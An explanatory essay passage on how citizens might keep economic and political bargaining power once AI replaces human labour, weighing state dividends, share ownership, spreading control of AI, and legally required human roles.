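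Paying the revenue out to citizens has the same problem. Kulveit and colleagues warn that redistribution would make people depend on the state for their income while the state no longer depended on them. Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016, after oil revenue collapsed, the governor cut the payment by about half, to $1,022, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. Alaskans could defend the dividend only with their votes. Those votes have some influence, because politicians have argued about the dividend at almost every election since then and no one has dared to abolish it.

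### Owning shares instead

Citizens might be safer if they owned AI companies directly. A dividend from shares is a property right, which is harder to cancel than a government payment. Millions of shareholders would also have a reason to defend it. Many people already own some shares through their pensions. Broad ownership would also prevent a few owners from receiving all the profits and using them to buy political influence.

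Shares are still a weak substitute for work as a source of bargaining power. Dockworkers can stop a port by striking, but when shareholders sell in protest, somebody else buys the shares and the company carries on. Shareholders could vote together to replace the directors, but each of 100 million small owners has almost no reason to study the question, and most would leave their votes to a fund manager. Ownership also depends on the protection of courts and police, so it can't be the only safeguard against a state that controls both.

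People who owned the most valuable asset of one era have sometimes lost power in the next. Kulveit and colleagues cite England's landed aristocracy, who began the industrial revolution with most of the wealth but lost power to entrepreneurs during it. Citizens given shares in today's AI companies could lose ground in the same way if other companies overtook them.

Drago and Laine would rather spread control of AI itself. They want developers to build systems that make people more productive for as long as possible, and later to give everyone AI that answers to its user. People who controlled a useful part of the economy's AI could refuse to let others use it, which would restore something like the power to strike. This works only if their systems are good enough that companies and governments would miss them, and a large company with more computing power could probably do without them.

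Another approach is to keep people in the jobs where refusal matters most. A law could require human soldiers, police officers, judges and senior officials even after machines could do their work more cheaply, much as the port contract requires workers beside new cranes. Kulveit and colleagues suggest mandatory human oversight of critical decisions but regard such limits mainly as stopgaps, because the temptation to evade them grows with their cost. A country might also fear that a rival without such rules would have a stronger army. And the rules would add cost without restraining anyone if people approved whatever a machine proposed, or if the government could replace them with machines as soon as they objected.
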